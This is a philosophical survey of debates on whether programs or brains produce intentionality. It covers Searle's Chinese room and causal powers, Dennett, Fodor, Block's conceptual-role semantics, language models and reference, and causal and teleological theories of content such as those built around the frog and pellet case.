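| **Actual cause:** the brain's biochemistry in fact causes human thoughts. | Asserts it |
| **Sufficiency:** the right processes in the brain are enough for thoughts. | Asserts it |
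| **This very chemistry:** nothing with a different chemistry could think. | Leaves it open |
| **Some physical power:** a thinking thing needs a physical power that running a program doesn't guarantee. | Asserts it |

Almost nobody in the debate denies that the brain's chemistry causes our thoughts. A computational functionalist can say that it does so by running a program, much as the voltages in a calculator cause it to display a 4.

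The sufficiency claim is more controversial than it looks. In *Intentionality, Artificial Intelligence and the Causal Powers of the Brain*, a sympathetic reconstruction of Searle's view, Whitmer explains the claim with a case in which one person sees a tree and another hallucinates one. Searle thinks both could be in exactly the same intentional state if the same things were going on in their brains. The only difference would be that the first person's state is satisfied and the second's isn't. He says the same of a brain kept alive in a vat, which could have thoughts about trees even if no tree had played any part in causing them. People who think that content depends on causal links with the world, or on a history of natural selection, will disagree. They could accept everything Searle says against strong AI and still deny that what happens inside the skull is enough for intentionality.

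Searle's passages about Martians and artificial machines show that he does not think intentionality requires the brain's exact chemistry, though the sentence about lactation is easy to read that way. Whitmer quotes Searle saying that a system with mental states "might use a different chemistry", and that it is testable whether silicon could replace the electrochemical basis of intentionality in a damaged brain.

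The remaining claim, about some physical power, is the one Searle needs against strong AI. The power must be one that two machines running the same program need not share, since every running program needs some physical powers, if only to keep its symbols from changing at random. But it wouldn't have to be biological, or even chemical, since a camera linking the machine's symbols to actual hamburgers might supply such a power. Searle rejects this suggestion because of his answer to the robot reply and because he thinks the brain's internal processes are enough.

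The comparison with water fits this combination of claims better than the comparison with milk. Mercury and alcohol are liquids too, so liquidity doesn't require H<sub>2</sub>O. But it does require real particles exerting forces on one another, and a computer simulation of them isn't wet. What counts as milk depends largely on what is in it, so the comparison with milk suggests a dependence on one particular chemistry that Searle doesn't assert.

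### What does the brain produce?

Dennett called his 1980 commentary on Searle *The milk of human intentionality*. Searle answered that he doesn't think of intentionality as a fluid, and that intentional states are just states, processes and events in the brain. But Dennett's complaint doesn't depend on the fluid. In 1987 Dennett distinguished two claims that he thinks people confuse:

- **(S)** No program by itself could produce what a brain produces, namely mental phenomena with content.
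- **(D)** Nobody could program an electronic digital computer to produce what a brain produces, namely control of the swift, intelligent activity of normal human beings.

Searle holds (S). Dennett thinks (S) is incoherent given what Searle means by it, and that (D) might be true. They disagree about what the brain produces. If it produces control, then any device that guides a body through the world as well as a brain does produces the same thing, whatever the device is made of. If the brain produces something else, a device might control the body perfectly without producing it. Searle accepted the second possibility, telling Dennett in a letter that "control powers by themselves are irrelevant."

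The comparison with milk can't settle the dispute between Searle and Dennett, because they disagree about what the brain produces. Everyone agrees on what milk is, and a chemist can test a sample without knowing anything about the cow. The comparison will seem natural to someone who already believes that the brain makes content as a further thing, over and above control, but it gives no one else a reason to believe this. Dennett, in turn, has to show that there is no such further thing, and he tries to do so by arguing that all intentionality is derived.

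Boden (1990), in *Escaping from the Chinese Room*, criticises Searle's comparison of intentionality with photosynthesis. According to *Boden's Reply*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, she accepts that biochemistry produces intentionality but finds the claim mysterious. Biochemists can explain, molecule by molecule, how chlorophyll helps to make carbohydrates, but nobody can explain in the same way how neurons make a thought about hamburgers, and philosophers don't agree on what intentionality is. She adds that scientists who study the neural basis of intentionality are interested in neurons' capacity to carry information. The rods and cones in the eye, for example, matter because they detect light and pass the information on, which some electronic devices can also do.

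The chemistry could matter even though we don't know the mechanism. Photosynthesis depended on chlorophyll long before anyone understood how. But because we don't know the mechanism, we can't yet say which features of neurons a substitute would need. Searle thinks the word "information" is ambiguous. If processing information involves understanding it, he denies that computers do it. If it only means taking something in, transforming it and putting something out, then rainstorms do it too, and we can learn nothing about minds from the similarity between computers and brains. Boden needs an intermediate sense that applies to eyes and perhaps cameras but not to rainstorms. Theories that explain content by causal links or biological functions are attempts to define one.

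Photosynthesis is also a less simple case than either of them needed. Some salt-loving microbes have no chlorophyll and capture light with a purple protein that contains retinal, a form of vitamin A. They use the light to store energy, but not to make sugar. Whether they do what a leaf does depends on whether we mean harvesting light or making sugar, and we can't settle that by learning more chemistry. Similarly, we would need to know what counts as intentionality before we could find out whether Martians have it.

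Searle's comparisons of intentionality to milk and sugar may have a deeper problem. *Fear and loathing (and other intentional states) in Searle's chinese room* (1990) defends the thesis that intentionality is a primitive relation that biological phenomena exemplify, against Searle's claim that it is a biological phenomenon. A cow is heavier than a dog, and both are biological, but being heavier than something isn't a biological relation, since a tractor can be heavier than a dog too. If being about hamburgers is also a relation, then we can't tell whether a computer could stand in it from the fact that all the known examples are biological. This doesn't refute Searle, since some relations, such as being the mother of, do hold only between living things. But milk and sugar aren't relations, so comparing intentionality to them can't show whether it is one of those.

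### Simulated storms and simulated calculators

Searle points out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a five-alarm fire to burn the neighbourhood down, or a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched, and he asks why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand. He thinks that people who expect this confuse simulation with duplication, and that the mistake is the same whether the simulation is of pain, love or the weather.

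But some simulations do duplicate what they simulate. A laptop program can simulate a pocket calculator, including its rules for turning 0010 + 0010 into 0100, and the simulated calculator adds 2 and 2 as well as the real one does. A simulated chess player can also beat a person in a real game. Unlike raining, adding and playing chess are a matter of which steps lead to which, and a good simulation has the same steps. If understanding is like adding in this way, a simulation of it could understand.

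Searle can accept that a simulated pocket calculator duplicates the intentionality of a real one, because on his view that intentionality is only derived. A person who adds 2 and 2 is also thinking about numbers, and the example doesn't show that a simulation would duplicate that thinking.

I think the storm and calculator examples are about equally strong. The storm shows that simulating something isn't always enough to produce it, and the calculator shows that it sometimes is. Neither shows which kind of thing understanding is, and each side picks the example that fits what it already believes about understanding.

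The storm example is also misleading in one respect, because the simulation isn't connected to anything. A program that simulated a pilot could fly a real aeroplane if engineers connected it to the controls. If the brain's product is control, as Dennett thinks, then a connected simulation of a brain could produce it too, provided it ran fast enough.

### Could anyone test for equal causal powers?

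To check whether a machine has causal powers equal to the brain's, we would need to know what to look for. Whitmer suggests that a non-human brain would have the right powers if its parts interacted electrically in a way analogous to the parts of a human brain. He thinks silicon chips could qualify if each one affected its neighbours just as the neuron it replaced had done. A program that only described those effects would not qualify, and neither would an anthill or a collection of beer cans, even if they ran the program.

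That would be a fairly definite test, but Whitmer then relaxes it. He allows that parts interacting magnetically or optically might do just as well, if they had the appropriate causal powers. The test is then circular, because his only way of telling which powers are appropriate is that they produce intentional states. It also becomes unclear why beer cans fail. Searle says that stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes are the wrong kind of stuff, which is hard to dispute as a hunch, but if we don't know which powers of neurons matter, we don't know that water pipes lack them.

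Searle grants that, for all he knows, a device made of silicon chips could perfectly mimic the input and output of a human brain, and he says that it is an empirical question whether the device would have intentionality. Dennett asks what evidence could answer it. If surgeons found silicon chips in your head, then according to Searle you would know that chips can produce intentionality, but nobody else would. If they found chips in someone else's head, her intelligent behaviour would be no evidence that she had a mind. Dennett adds that, for all Searle has said, perhaps only right-handed people have minds and the brains of left-handed people merely mimic theirs, and asking left-handed people would not settle the matter.

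Searle can reasonably answer that left-handers' brains are very similar to right-handers' brains, and that similar causes usually have similar effects. He attributes minds to dogs and apes for the same reason. But this reasoning works only for creatures built like us, and the dispute is about things that are built differently, such as computers.

Searle compares the brain's causal powers to an engine's. An engineer can measure an engine's power on a test bench before anyone puts it in a car, but we have no comparable test for the power to produce intentionality. We can observe what a system does and what goes on inside it, but without a theory of which internal processes matter, we can't tell from these observations whether it has that power. Searle admitted that he didn't know how the brain produces mental states. If neuroscientists found out, engineers could ask whether silicon can do the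 same thing, and the question would then be as empirical as he says it is. Until then, we can't use "equal causal powers" to predict anything in particular about any machine.

Dennett's claim (D) gives biochemistry a role that is easier to test: making thinking *fast*. He cites the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski's estimate that the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, some 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the 1980s. Dennett speculates that the true figure might be much higher if molecules inside each neuron also process information. In that case, a computer could run the right program and still be too slow to cope with the world, just as a perfect weather simulation is useless if it finishes after the storm. He reports the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás's objection that signals from single molecules would spread through the cell too slowly for the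 molecules' speed to be useful, and he concedes that the argument is "inconclusive at best".

Even so, Dennett was prepared to bet a considerable sum that anything as clever in real time as C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, would have an organic brain controlling it. Programs running on ordinary chips now hold fluent conversations without delay, so conversing at human speed doesn't require neurons. But Dennett's bet covered the whole range of what people do, including finding their way around a room.

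## Functionalism and meaning from the role a state plays

If chemistry matters to thinking only because it makes thinking fast, as Dennett suspected, then something else must make a brain state a thought about rain. Functionalists say it is the role the state plays. The best-known argument for this comes from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, who was replying in the 1960s to materialists who thought that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, so that pain, for example, is a certain sort of neural activity. People, reptiles and octopuses can presumably all feel pain, so if these materialists were right, there would have to be one physical and chemical state that they are all in when, and only when, they are in pain. The same would have to hold for hunger and every other mental state that different species share. This seems unlikely, because their brains are so different.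 It is more plausible that the animals share a state that plays a certain role, in that injury tends to cause it and it makes them pull away.

A materialist could reply that human pain and octopus pain are two different states with one name. That reply is harder to accept for beliefs. If a woman and a Martian both bring in their washing because they believe it is raining, we explain their behaviour in the same way, and that explanation would fail if the two beliefs had nothing in common.

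But multiple realisability supports less than some functionalists want. Putnam's animals are evidence that pain doesn't need one particular anatomy, but they all have neurons that signal with many of the same chemicals, so they aren't evidence that pain can occur without those chemicals. Martians might show that, but they are hypothetical. Searle can accept multiple realisability too, since he allows that beings with a different chemistry might think and denies only that the right organisation is enough for thought.

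In 1978 the American philosopher Ned Block described a case that seems to support Searle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, every citizen of China gets a list of phone numbers and rings them whenever their own phone rings. The lists make the pattern of calls match the pattern of neural firings in a person in pain. It is hard to believe that the population as a whole would then feel pain when no individual citizen did. But Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, judged that such cases count most strongly against functionalist theories of *experience*, and that a functionalist theory of intentional states might still be right. He agrees with Searle that a thinking machine would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's. But he argues that if our own states are intentional because of how they function, a machine with the same functional organisation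 would also have equivalent powers.

### How a machine that detects only shapes can respect meaning

Jerry Fodor gave functionalists an account of what that organisation might be. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, he held that thinking is computation over mental representations structured much like sentences. They have a syntax, and the meaning of a representation depends on the meanings of its parts. Under what he called the *formality condition*, mental processes can respond to representations only by their shape.

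Someone who believes that it is raining and windy will conclude that it is raining, apparently because of what the belief *means*. As a defender of beliefs, Fodor needed to explain how a mechanism that detects only shapes could draw the same conclusion.

Let P be "it is raining" and Q be "it is windy", and suppose a machine stores the string "P and Q". One of its rules applies to any string with "and" in the middle, and copies out whatever is to the left of it. The machine therefore writes "P". To check whether the rule is safe, we can go through the four possible kinds of weather:

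| P | Q | P and Q | P or Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | **true** | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| false | true | false | **true** |
| false | false | false | false |

The rule that copies out the left side of "P and Q" can never lead from a truth to a falsehood, because "P and Q" is true only in the top row, and P is true there too. A rule that copied out the left side of "P or Q" would be just as easy to build, but it would fail in the third row, where it is windy but not raining, so "P or Q" is true and P is false. If an engineer builds in only rules that never lead from a truth to a falsehood, the machine's physical causes and effects will match valid inferences, even though nothing in it responds to what the symbols mean.

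This explains how a physical process can conform to the meanings of symbols, which had seemed mysterious, but it doesn't explain where those meanings come from. To check the rule, we already had to know that "and" means *and*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that logicians state the rules for a system of symbols separately from its interpretation, and that they need a further proof to show that the rules preserve truth. So Searle can accept all of Fodor's account of inference and still hold that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics.

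Fodor himself came to doubt that all thinking works in this way. For instance, whether a new belief simplifies someone's view of the world depends on her other beliefs, not just on the shape of the new one. Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, argue that his reasoning is self-defeating. Even if Fodor was right, his doubt is about how much of thinking is computation over shapes, and it leaves the account of "P and Q" intact.

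### "And" works better than "dog"

Conceptual-role semantics tries to supply the missing meaning. It says that a symbol means what it does because of its role in reasoning, and "and" is its best case. Suppose we find the unfamiliar symbol "&" in a machine that follows three rules:

- From "X & Y", write "X".
- From "X & Y", write "Y".
- From "X" and "Y" together, write "X & Y".

Suppose also that these rules never lead from truth to falsehood. Then "X & Y" can't be true when X is false (by the first rule) or when Y is false (by the second), and it must be true when both are true (by the third). Only the truth table for "and" fits. So a symbol's role can rule out interpretations, which partly answers Searle's claim that symbols have only the meaning someone outside gives them. The answer is partial because we assumed that X and Y are the sort of thing that can be true, and shapes alone don't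 guarantee that.

Block gives a similar account of "if", stated as what a thinker tends to do. A symbol in someone's head means "if" in "if Felix is a cat, Felix is an animal" when it has effects like these:

- Adding "Felix is a cat" tends to produce "Felix is an animal".
- Adding "Felix is not an animal" tends to produce "Felix is not a cat".
- The question "is Felix an animal?" tends to start a search for "Felix is a cat".

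Conceptual role covers only some of a symbol's causes and effects. Block compares it to the culinary role of herring, which includes the ways herring affect human dining or are affected by it, but not other effects they may have, such as occasionally amusing penguins.

Block also uses an example to show that a string has no meaning apart from the system that uses it. Given "CDAOTG", a device that reads only the odd-numbered letters reads "CAT", while one that reads only the even-numbered letters reads "DOG". He also points out that roles explain how people learn some words that nobody can define for them. In his first physics course, he met "force", "mass" and "energy" all at once and never learned definitions of them in words he already knew. Instead, he learned how the new terms relate to one another and how to use them to get the right numbers.

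The meaning of "dog" is much harder to explain by the inferences people draw. A person who thinks that something is a dog may infer that it is an animal, that it barks, and that it might bite. If only the inferences that hold by definition determine meaning, such as the one to "animal", then "dog" and "cat" have the same meaning. If every inference does, then two people who disagree about whether dogs are dangerous have different concepts of a dog, and it is unclear what they are disagreeing about.

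Block responds that two meanings are more or less similar along many dimensions, rather than either the same or different. He compares this to decision theory, which replaced believing or not believing with degrees of belief. But to compare my "dog" with yours, we would have to match my "bark" with your "bark", and it isn't obvious how to do that if "bark" also gets its meaning from its place in the network. Block admits that his proposal is more a framework for a theory than a theory.

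These difficulties don't arise for "and" because a few rules fix its role completely and because, unlike "dog," which has to be about dogs, it doesn't have to be about any objects.

### The same program for a war and a game of chess

Fodor did not think that a state's role could give "dog" its meaning. Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, quotes him distinguishing two claims that functionalists tend to treat as one. Fodor accepts that a state counts as a belief because of its connections to the thinker's perceptions, actions and other mental states. He denies that these connections also give the belief its particular content, such as that it is raining. Dennett thinks that by denying this, Fodor gives up "the chief beauty of functionalism".

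Fodor's best-known example against role theories comes from his 1978 article *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother*. In it, Fodor argues against the view, popular in AI at the time, that the meaning of a sentence is the set of procedures a computer carries out on it. He pointed out that a computer might go through exactly the same steps in running a program that simulates a war as in running one that simulates a chess game.

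A program might store the position of a unit on a grid, with a rule that moves the unit any distance along a row until it meets an enemy, which it then removes. One programmer might have written this rule for a tank in a desert, and another for a rook in chess. Without the pictures on the screen, we couldn't tell from the machine's workings which it was. So if the machine's states are about tanks and not rooks, something besides their inner role must make them so. The systems reply to the Chinese room doesn't help here, because the whole system is the same in both cases. The example also doesn't depend on the more radical claim that anything can count as computing anything, since everyone can agree about which program the machine is running.

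Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, claims that syntax *is* sufficient for meaning in any domain where correctness can be specified. He argues that Searle's rule book can't just list answers, because a Chinese speaker could ask it to multiply any two numbers, and there are infinitely many pairs. A finite book would need a general method, and Choi says a system with such a method knows its domain. This is a good reason not to think of the rule book as a giant phrase book. But the same moves are correct for the tank and the rook, so getting them right doesn't make the program's states about one rather than the other. Whoever specifies the correct outputs must first say what the domain is.

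A better reply to Fodor is that his example works only because the programs are so simple. A person's beliefs about tanks connect with her beliefs about fuel, mud, noise and governments, and it is hard to think of another subject that would fit all those connections. This makes accidental matches much less likely, but it doesn't rule them out. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes is another compound, XYZ, instead of H<sub>2</sub>O. Someone there who knew no chemistry could use the word "water" in all the same inferences as someone here, but her word would be about XYZ.

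### Roles that reach into the world

Gilbert Harman, an American philosopher who did much to revive conceptual-role semantics, avoids the problem by counting a state's connections to things outside the head as part of its role. In a passage that Block quotes, Harman says that a concept is the concept *red* partly because of its role in perceiving red things, and the concept of danger partly because of how it affects action. On this view, a program's states could be about tanks if cameras and motors connected them to tanks in the right way. This is close to the robot reply to the Chinese room.

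Block calls Harman's roles "long-armed" and prefers short-armed ones that stop at the skin. He argues that Harman's roles have to extend so far that they include a whole theory of reference. A space traveller who lands in a lake on Twin Earth and radios home that he is "surrounded by water" has said something false, even though he is now seeing and splashing about in XYZ. So Harman has to say that the role depends on what the traveller *normally* refers to. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches can still talk about elms, and Harman handles this by including the role that "elm" plays in the minds of experts. Someone who overhears a conversation about Aristotle and misunderstands most of it can still refer to him, so the role may have to stretch back over two thousand years.

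Block instead divides meaning into two factors. He calls the short-armed role *narrow* meaning. The other factor, a thought's relations to things outside the thinker, determines what the thought refers to. Suppose a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth both notice that their trousers are on fire and jump into the nearest pool, thinking that "water" puts out fires. The man on Earth is thinking about H<sub>2</sub>O and his double about XYZ, but the role their thoughts share explains why they both jump.

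Block also uses two-factor theory to answer another example from Fodor's 1978 article. Fodor objected that if "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" meant *find out whether this sentence occurs in a certain library book*, it wouldn't be a question about Napoleon. Block replies that the procedures give only the narrow meaning, and the other factor makes the question about Napoleon. Fodor once accused him of a "fallacy of subtraction", since what remains of meaning without its relation to the world may not be meaning, just as redness without colour isn't a colourless sort of redness. Block thinks this is a quarrel over words. He is content to call narrow meaning a *determinant* of meaning, and says that what matters is its role in explaining what people do.

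On either Harman's view or Block's, running a program is not enough for a belief about tanks, because a program specifies only what happens between input and output. So Searle was right about that much, but neither Harman nor Block gives the brain's chemistry any special role in supplying what is missing.

### Language models and the octopus

Language models are an obvious test for these theories, because a model that learns only from text gets a lot of information about how words relate to one another but never encounters the things they stand for. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that such a model can't learn meanings. They imagined an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people's conversation. Its skill with the word "coconut" wouldn't help it pick out a coconut.

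In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that Bender and Koller simply assume that reference is the key to meaning. People understand "justice", which has no obvious referent, and "aphid-sized accordion", which has none at all. Even "postage stamp" doesn't get its meaning from the stamps we have seen, since we can imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps bigger than a house, or scent marks that intelligent ants use as stamps. These all count as stamps roughly because someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter to have it delivered. A model that has learned how "stamp" relates to "pay", "letter" and "deliver" has therefore learned an important part of what "stamp" means.

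They also explain how text could teach a model these relations. People's concepts shape what they write, so a learner can infer the concepts from the writing, much as astronomers can infer a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They say that whether a given model has learned them is an empirical question that depends on how its internal states relate to one another, and that the model's training to predict words doesn't settle it.

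The examples are convincing evidence that a word can have meaning without a referent, but they don't show that a whole network of words could have meaning without any referents. We understand "aphid-sized accordion" because we understand "aphid" and "accordion", and aphids and accordions exist. Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that a whole network could do this either. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and accept that the octopus lacks some of the role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like. They also report that a model trained on text recovered much of the geometry of colour space, and that language models needed only a few examples to line up their own structure with the real one. This fits Block's theory well, because the text supplied the relations between the colours, but examples were needed to establish which colour was which.

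Later replies to Bender and Koller have tried to show that models' words refer to things too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument that Mandelkern and Linzen make in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), that words can refer without the speaker ever perceiving the thing. We can talk about the mathematician Peano because we belong to a community in which his name has a history of use, and models that learn from the community's writing may inherit reference in much the same way. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist, argued in 2023 that researchers should settle the matter by studying models' representations as well as by thought experiment. In a 2022 survey of researchers in language processing, about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Many models now also take in images and operate software, which gives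 them some of the connections that Harman asked for and the octopus lacked.

Inheriting reference must take more than picking up a word, since a parrot that repeats "Peano" presumably isn't talking about Peano. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, someone who learns a name has to *intend* to use it for the same thing as the people she got it from. If language models need that intention too, the argument assumes that they already have one of the intentional states in dispute. If they can inherit reference without it, the argument's defenders need some other difference between a model and a parrot. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that language models differ in having rich, structured internal states that cause what they write.

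## Causal and evolutionary theories of meaning

If a state's inner role can't make it about tanks and not rooks, perhaps its connections to actual tanks can. The philosopher Dennis Stampe supported this idea in 1977 with the example of a photograph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives a version with identical twins, Judy and Trudy. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like Trudy, but it is of Judy because she was in front of the camera. An expert who examined only the print couldn't tell which twin it showed. On a causal theory of content, a thought is likewise about dogs because of how it is connected to dogs, and someone who examined only the thinker's brain chemistry, or only the program her brain was running, couldn't tell what she was thinking about. Causal theorists disagree about which connections matter.

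### Why information leaves no room for error

The American philosopher Fred Dretske gave an exact version of the idea in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). He defined what it is for a signal *r* to carry the information that something, *s*, has a feature F, for a receiver who already knows *k*. Two conditions have to hold:

- P(*s* is F | *r* and *k*) = 1
- P(*s* is F | *k*) < 1

In other words, the signal makes it certain that *s* is F, which wasn't certain beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives one of Dretske's examples. If there is somebody at the door whenever a doorbell rings in his neighbourhood, a ringing bell indicates a visitor. If people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels start ringing them, the bell no longer indicates a visitor, even when a visitor rings it.

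Dretske required certainty because he wanted information to survive a chain of signals. Suppose a probability of 0.9 were enough. The bell might make it 0.9 probable that someone pressed the button, and a pressed button might make it 0.9 probable that there is a visitor. The bell could then make a visitor only 0.81 probable (0.9 × 0.9). The bell would carry the information that someone pressed the button, and the pressed button would carry the information that there is a visitor, but the bell wouldn't carry the information that there is a visitor.

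Because carrying information requires certainty, information can't be false. If Colleen's spots carry the information that she has measles, then she has measles. But someone can believe that Colleen has measles when she doesn't, so believing it can't just be a matter of having a state that carries that information.

Dropping the demand for certainty doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that a state means whatever causes it. Out of the corner of your eye, you see some crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. This looks like a mistake, but both cats and crumpled paper cause the state, so the theory implies that it means "cat or crumpled paper" and that you are right. Anything that would cause an error becomes part of the content, so there are no errors. Fodor made this famous in 1984 as the *disjunction problem*. It also arises when nobody has made a mistake. A friend who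 talks about his childhood dog may remind you of your childhood cat, but your thought isn't about people talking about dogs.

### The frog and the pellet

A frog will dart out its tongue at almost anything small and dark that moves past its eyes. In a pond, this often gets it a fly, but the frog will also snap at pellets that an experimenter rolls past it. Let R be the state of the frog's visual system that triggers the snap. R might mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". The frog has made a mistake about the pellet if R means "fly" or "food", but not if R means "small dark moving thing".

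On the theory that a state means whatever causes it, R means "fly or pellet or anything else that sets it off", so the frog can't be wrong. Dretske's definition of information gives a similar result. Once pellets are around, R no longer makes it certain that a fly is present, but may still make it certain that something small, dark and moving is present.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor tried to pick out the right causes without using functions or history. His idea was that a fox in bad light makes us think "dog" only because dogs make us think "dog", whereas dogs would still do so if foxes didn't. Stated more exactly, a state "X" means X if:

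1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. If anything else, Y, causes "X"s, then the law connecting Ys to "X"s depends on the law connecting Xs to "X"s, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at a single time. It isn't a matter of which law came first.

Fodor needs the third condition because of cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivation doesn't mean "food".

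To apply the conditions to the frog, suppose that all flies turned large and white. They would no longer cause R, but pellets still would. The pellets' effect therefore doesn't depend on the flies' effect, so R doesn't mean "fly". The same reasoning rules out "food". Now suppose that small dark moving things in general stopped causing R. Flies and pellets would then stop causing it. Both effects therefore depend on the effect of small dark moving things, so R means "small dark moving thing".

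But R could also be about the pattern that small dark things cast on the frog's retina. If a distorting lens changed that pattern, small dark things would stop causing R, but the old pattern would still cause it. The law about the retina is therefore more fundamental, so on this theory R is about the frog's own eye. Fodor discussed this problem. It is less serious for people, who can recognise a dog by its look, bark or smell, so no single pattern is fundamental for them. But the law about dogs may not be fundamental either, since each pattern would still cause "dog" if dogs stopped producing it.

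Critics also ask what would make the dependence hold. "Dog" is presumably a brain event, and a well-placed electrode could cause it whether or not dogs do. On the theory, foxes cause "dog" only because dogs do. The natural explanation is that we mistake foxes for dogs, but this assumes that "dog" means dog, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

### Functions that a state can fail to perform

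Dretske's later theory, like Millikan's, explains error in terms of biological functions. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin. Similarly, a state can have the function of indicating something but fail to indicate it, in which case it misrepresents.

Dretske saw that this doesn't always give a definite answer. Some ocean bacteria that can't live in oxygen contain tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet can lead them up into water with more oxygen, where they die. The bacteria's magnets have then misrepresented if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The frog raises the same difficulty, since R's function could be to indicate flies or to indicate small dark moving things.

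Dretske's answer in 1986 was that definite content requires learning. If a creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, it has a state that isn't tied to any fixed list of cues, so the state is about the thing itself. A frog that had only one way of detecting flies and couldn't learn another would have no state with definite content. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, when the list of cues is complete. Dretske later dropped the learning requirement for content in general but kept it for contents that explain behaviour.

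Appeals to learning face a problem that Fodor had raised against Dretske's earlier work. Suppose a child has finished learning to recognise dogs, and a minute later she sees a fox and thinks "dog". She would have thought the same thing if the fox had gone by two minutes earlier, during the training. So why say that she learned "dog" and not "dog or fox"? If the answer is that her teacher meant dogs, then the teacher's intention explains the child's content, and something else has to explain the teacher's. A partial answer is that the teacher would have corrected her about the fox. Correction by a person still depends on what that person thinks, but some correction doesn't depend on anyone's thoughts, as when an animal mistakes a pebble for a berry and goes hungry.

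Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects more generally that a system can acquire the function of responding to an indicator only if it already has the right causal and functional organisation, so Dretske assumes part of what he set out to explain. That conclusion seems hasty. Conditioning needs a nervous system in which rewards strengthen some connections and not others, but it isn't obvious that such a system must already represent anything.

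Millikan looks at the systems that *use* a state. When a beaver splashes its tail, the users are the other beavers, which dive for cover. The splash means danger because diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger. It doesn't matter if most splashes were false alarms, as long as enough weren't. The users of R include the frog's system for catching prey. Natural selection preserved that system because it fed frogs, and it fed them only when there was food where they snapped. So R means "frog food", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

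One objection is that this method makes contents too specific. An infected fly wouldn't have helped the frog's ancestors, and neither would a healthy one with a crow nearby, so perhaps R means "uninfected food with no crow about". The philosopher Karen Neander avoids this by asking what the visual system was selected to respond to. It can't detect nutrients, infections or the intentions of crows, so natural selection can't have favoured it for responding to them. On her theory, R means something like "small dark moving thing", so the frog is right about the pellet, but a brain-damaged frog that snaps at the experimenter's hand is wrong.

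Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows how Millikan's and Neander's theories differ. The kimu are imaginary creatures that were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things produce. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Pietroski thinks the kimu see red and like it. Millikan accepts that on her theory the state means roughly "fewer snorf this way", even though a kimu might not recognise a snorf if it met one. On Neander's theory, the state represents red, as Pietroski thinks.

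| Theory | What R means | Is snapping at a pellet an error? |
|---|---|---|
| A state means whatever causes it | "fly or pellet or …" | No |
| Fodor | "small dark moving thing" (or a pattern on the retina) | No |
| Dretske (1986) | Nothing definite, if the frog can't learn new cues | No definite answer |
| Millikan | "frog food" | Yes |
| Neander | "small dark moving thing" | No |

Fodor thought no appeal to natural selection could decide between these contents. If all the small dark moving things in the pond were flies, snapping at flies was exactly as useful as snapping at small dark moving things. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts both pump and thump, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so pumping is the function. This works for hearts, but it doesn't decide what R means, because the frog got its food by detecting small dark moving things. Getting food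 and detecting small dark moving things are both part of the causal explanation, and Millikan and Neander have to add different rules for choosing between them.

Dennett and the British philosopher David Papineau accept that some simple animals' states may have no definite content. That seems reasonable for frogs, but a person can wonder whether a small dark moving thing is food, so her states must distinguish being food from being small, dark and moving. The philosopher Frances Egan commented in a blog discussion, *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, that no existing informational or function-based theory is enough to pick out such fine-grained contents.

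Function-based theories also have to explain thoughts about things that never helped anyone's ancestors, such as quarks or tomorrow. Millikan compares such cases to an octopus that matches its skin to a seabed no octopus has ever lain on. The new pattern still has the function of hiding the octopus, because that is the function of the mechanism that made it. A learning mechanism might give functions to new concepts in a similar way, though nobody has yet shown in detail how this would work for a concept like democracy.

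### Twin Earth and the chemistry of the brain

Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment also bears on whether mental content depends on brain chemistry. On Twin Earth, the lakes hold XYZ instead of H<sub>2</sub>O. Suppose a man on Earth who knows no chemistry and his double on Twin Earth each look at a glass of XYZ and think "that glass contains water". The man on Earth is wrong and his double is right, so their thoughts differ in content, even though their brains have the same chemistry and could be running the same program.

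The double's brain would not be an exact copy, because brains are mostly water and the double's would contain XYZ instead. But the argument works just as well with another substance. Putnam also imagined that the "aluminum" pots on Twin Earth are made of molybdenum, and a person doesn't need aluminum in the brain to think about aluminum pots.

If Putnam is right, the processes in a person's brain aren't enough to determine what that person is thinking about, which contradicts Searle. But the brain's chemistry could still be necessary. A creature might need the right chemistry to have any thoughts, and the right surroundings for those thoughts to be about water.

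Searle replied in *Intentionality* (1983). He thinks that what is in the head does determine what a thought is about, because the thought refers to the thinker's own experience. By "water", each man means roughly *whatever has the same structure as the stuff causing this experience*. The two men's thoughts have the same type of content, but "this experience" refers to a different experience for each man, and different stuff causes each experience. Similarly, two people can both think "I am hungry", and one can be right and the other wrong even though they represent themselves in the same way.

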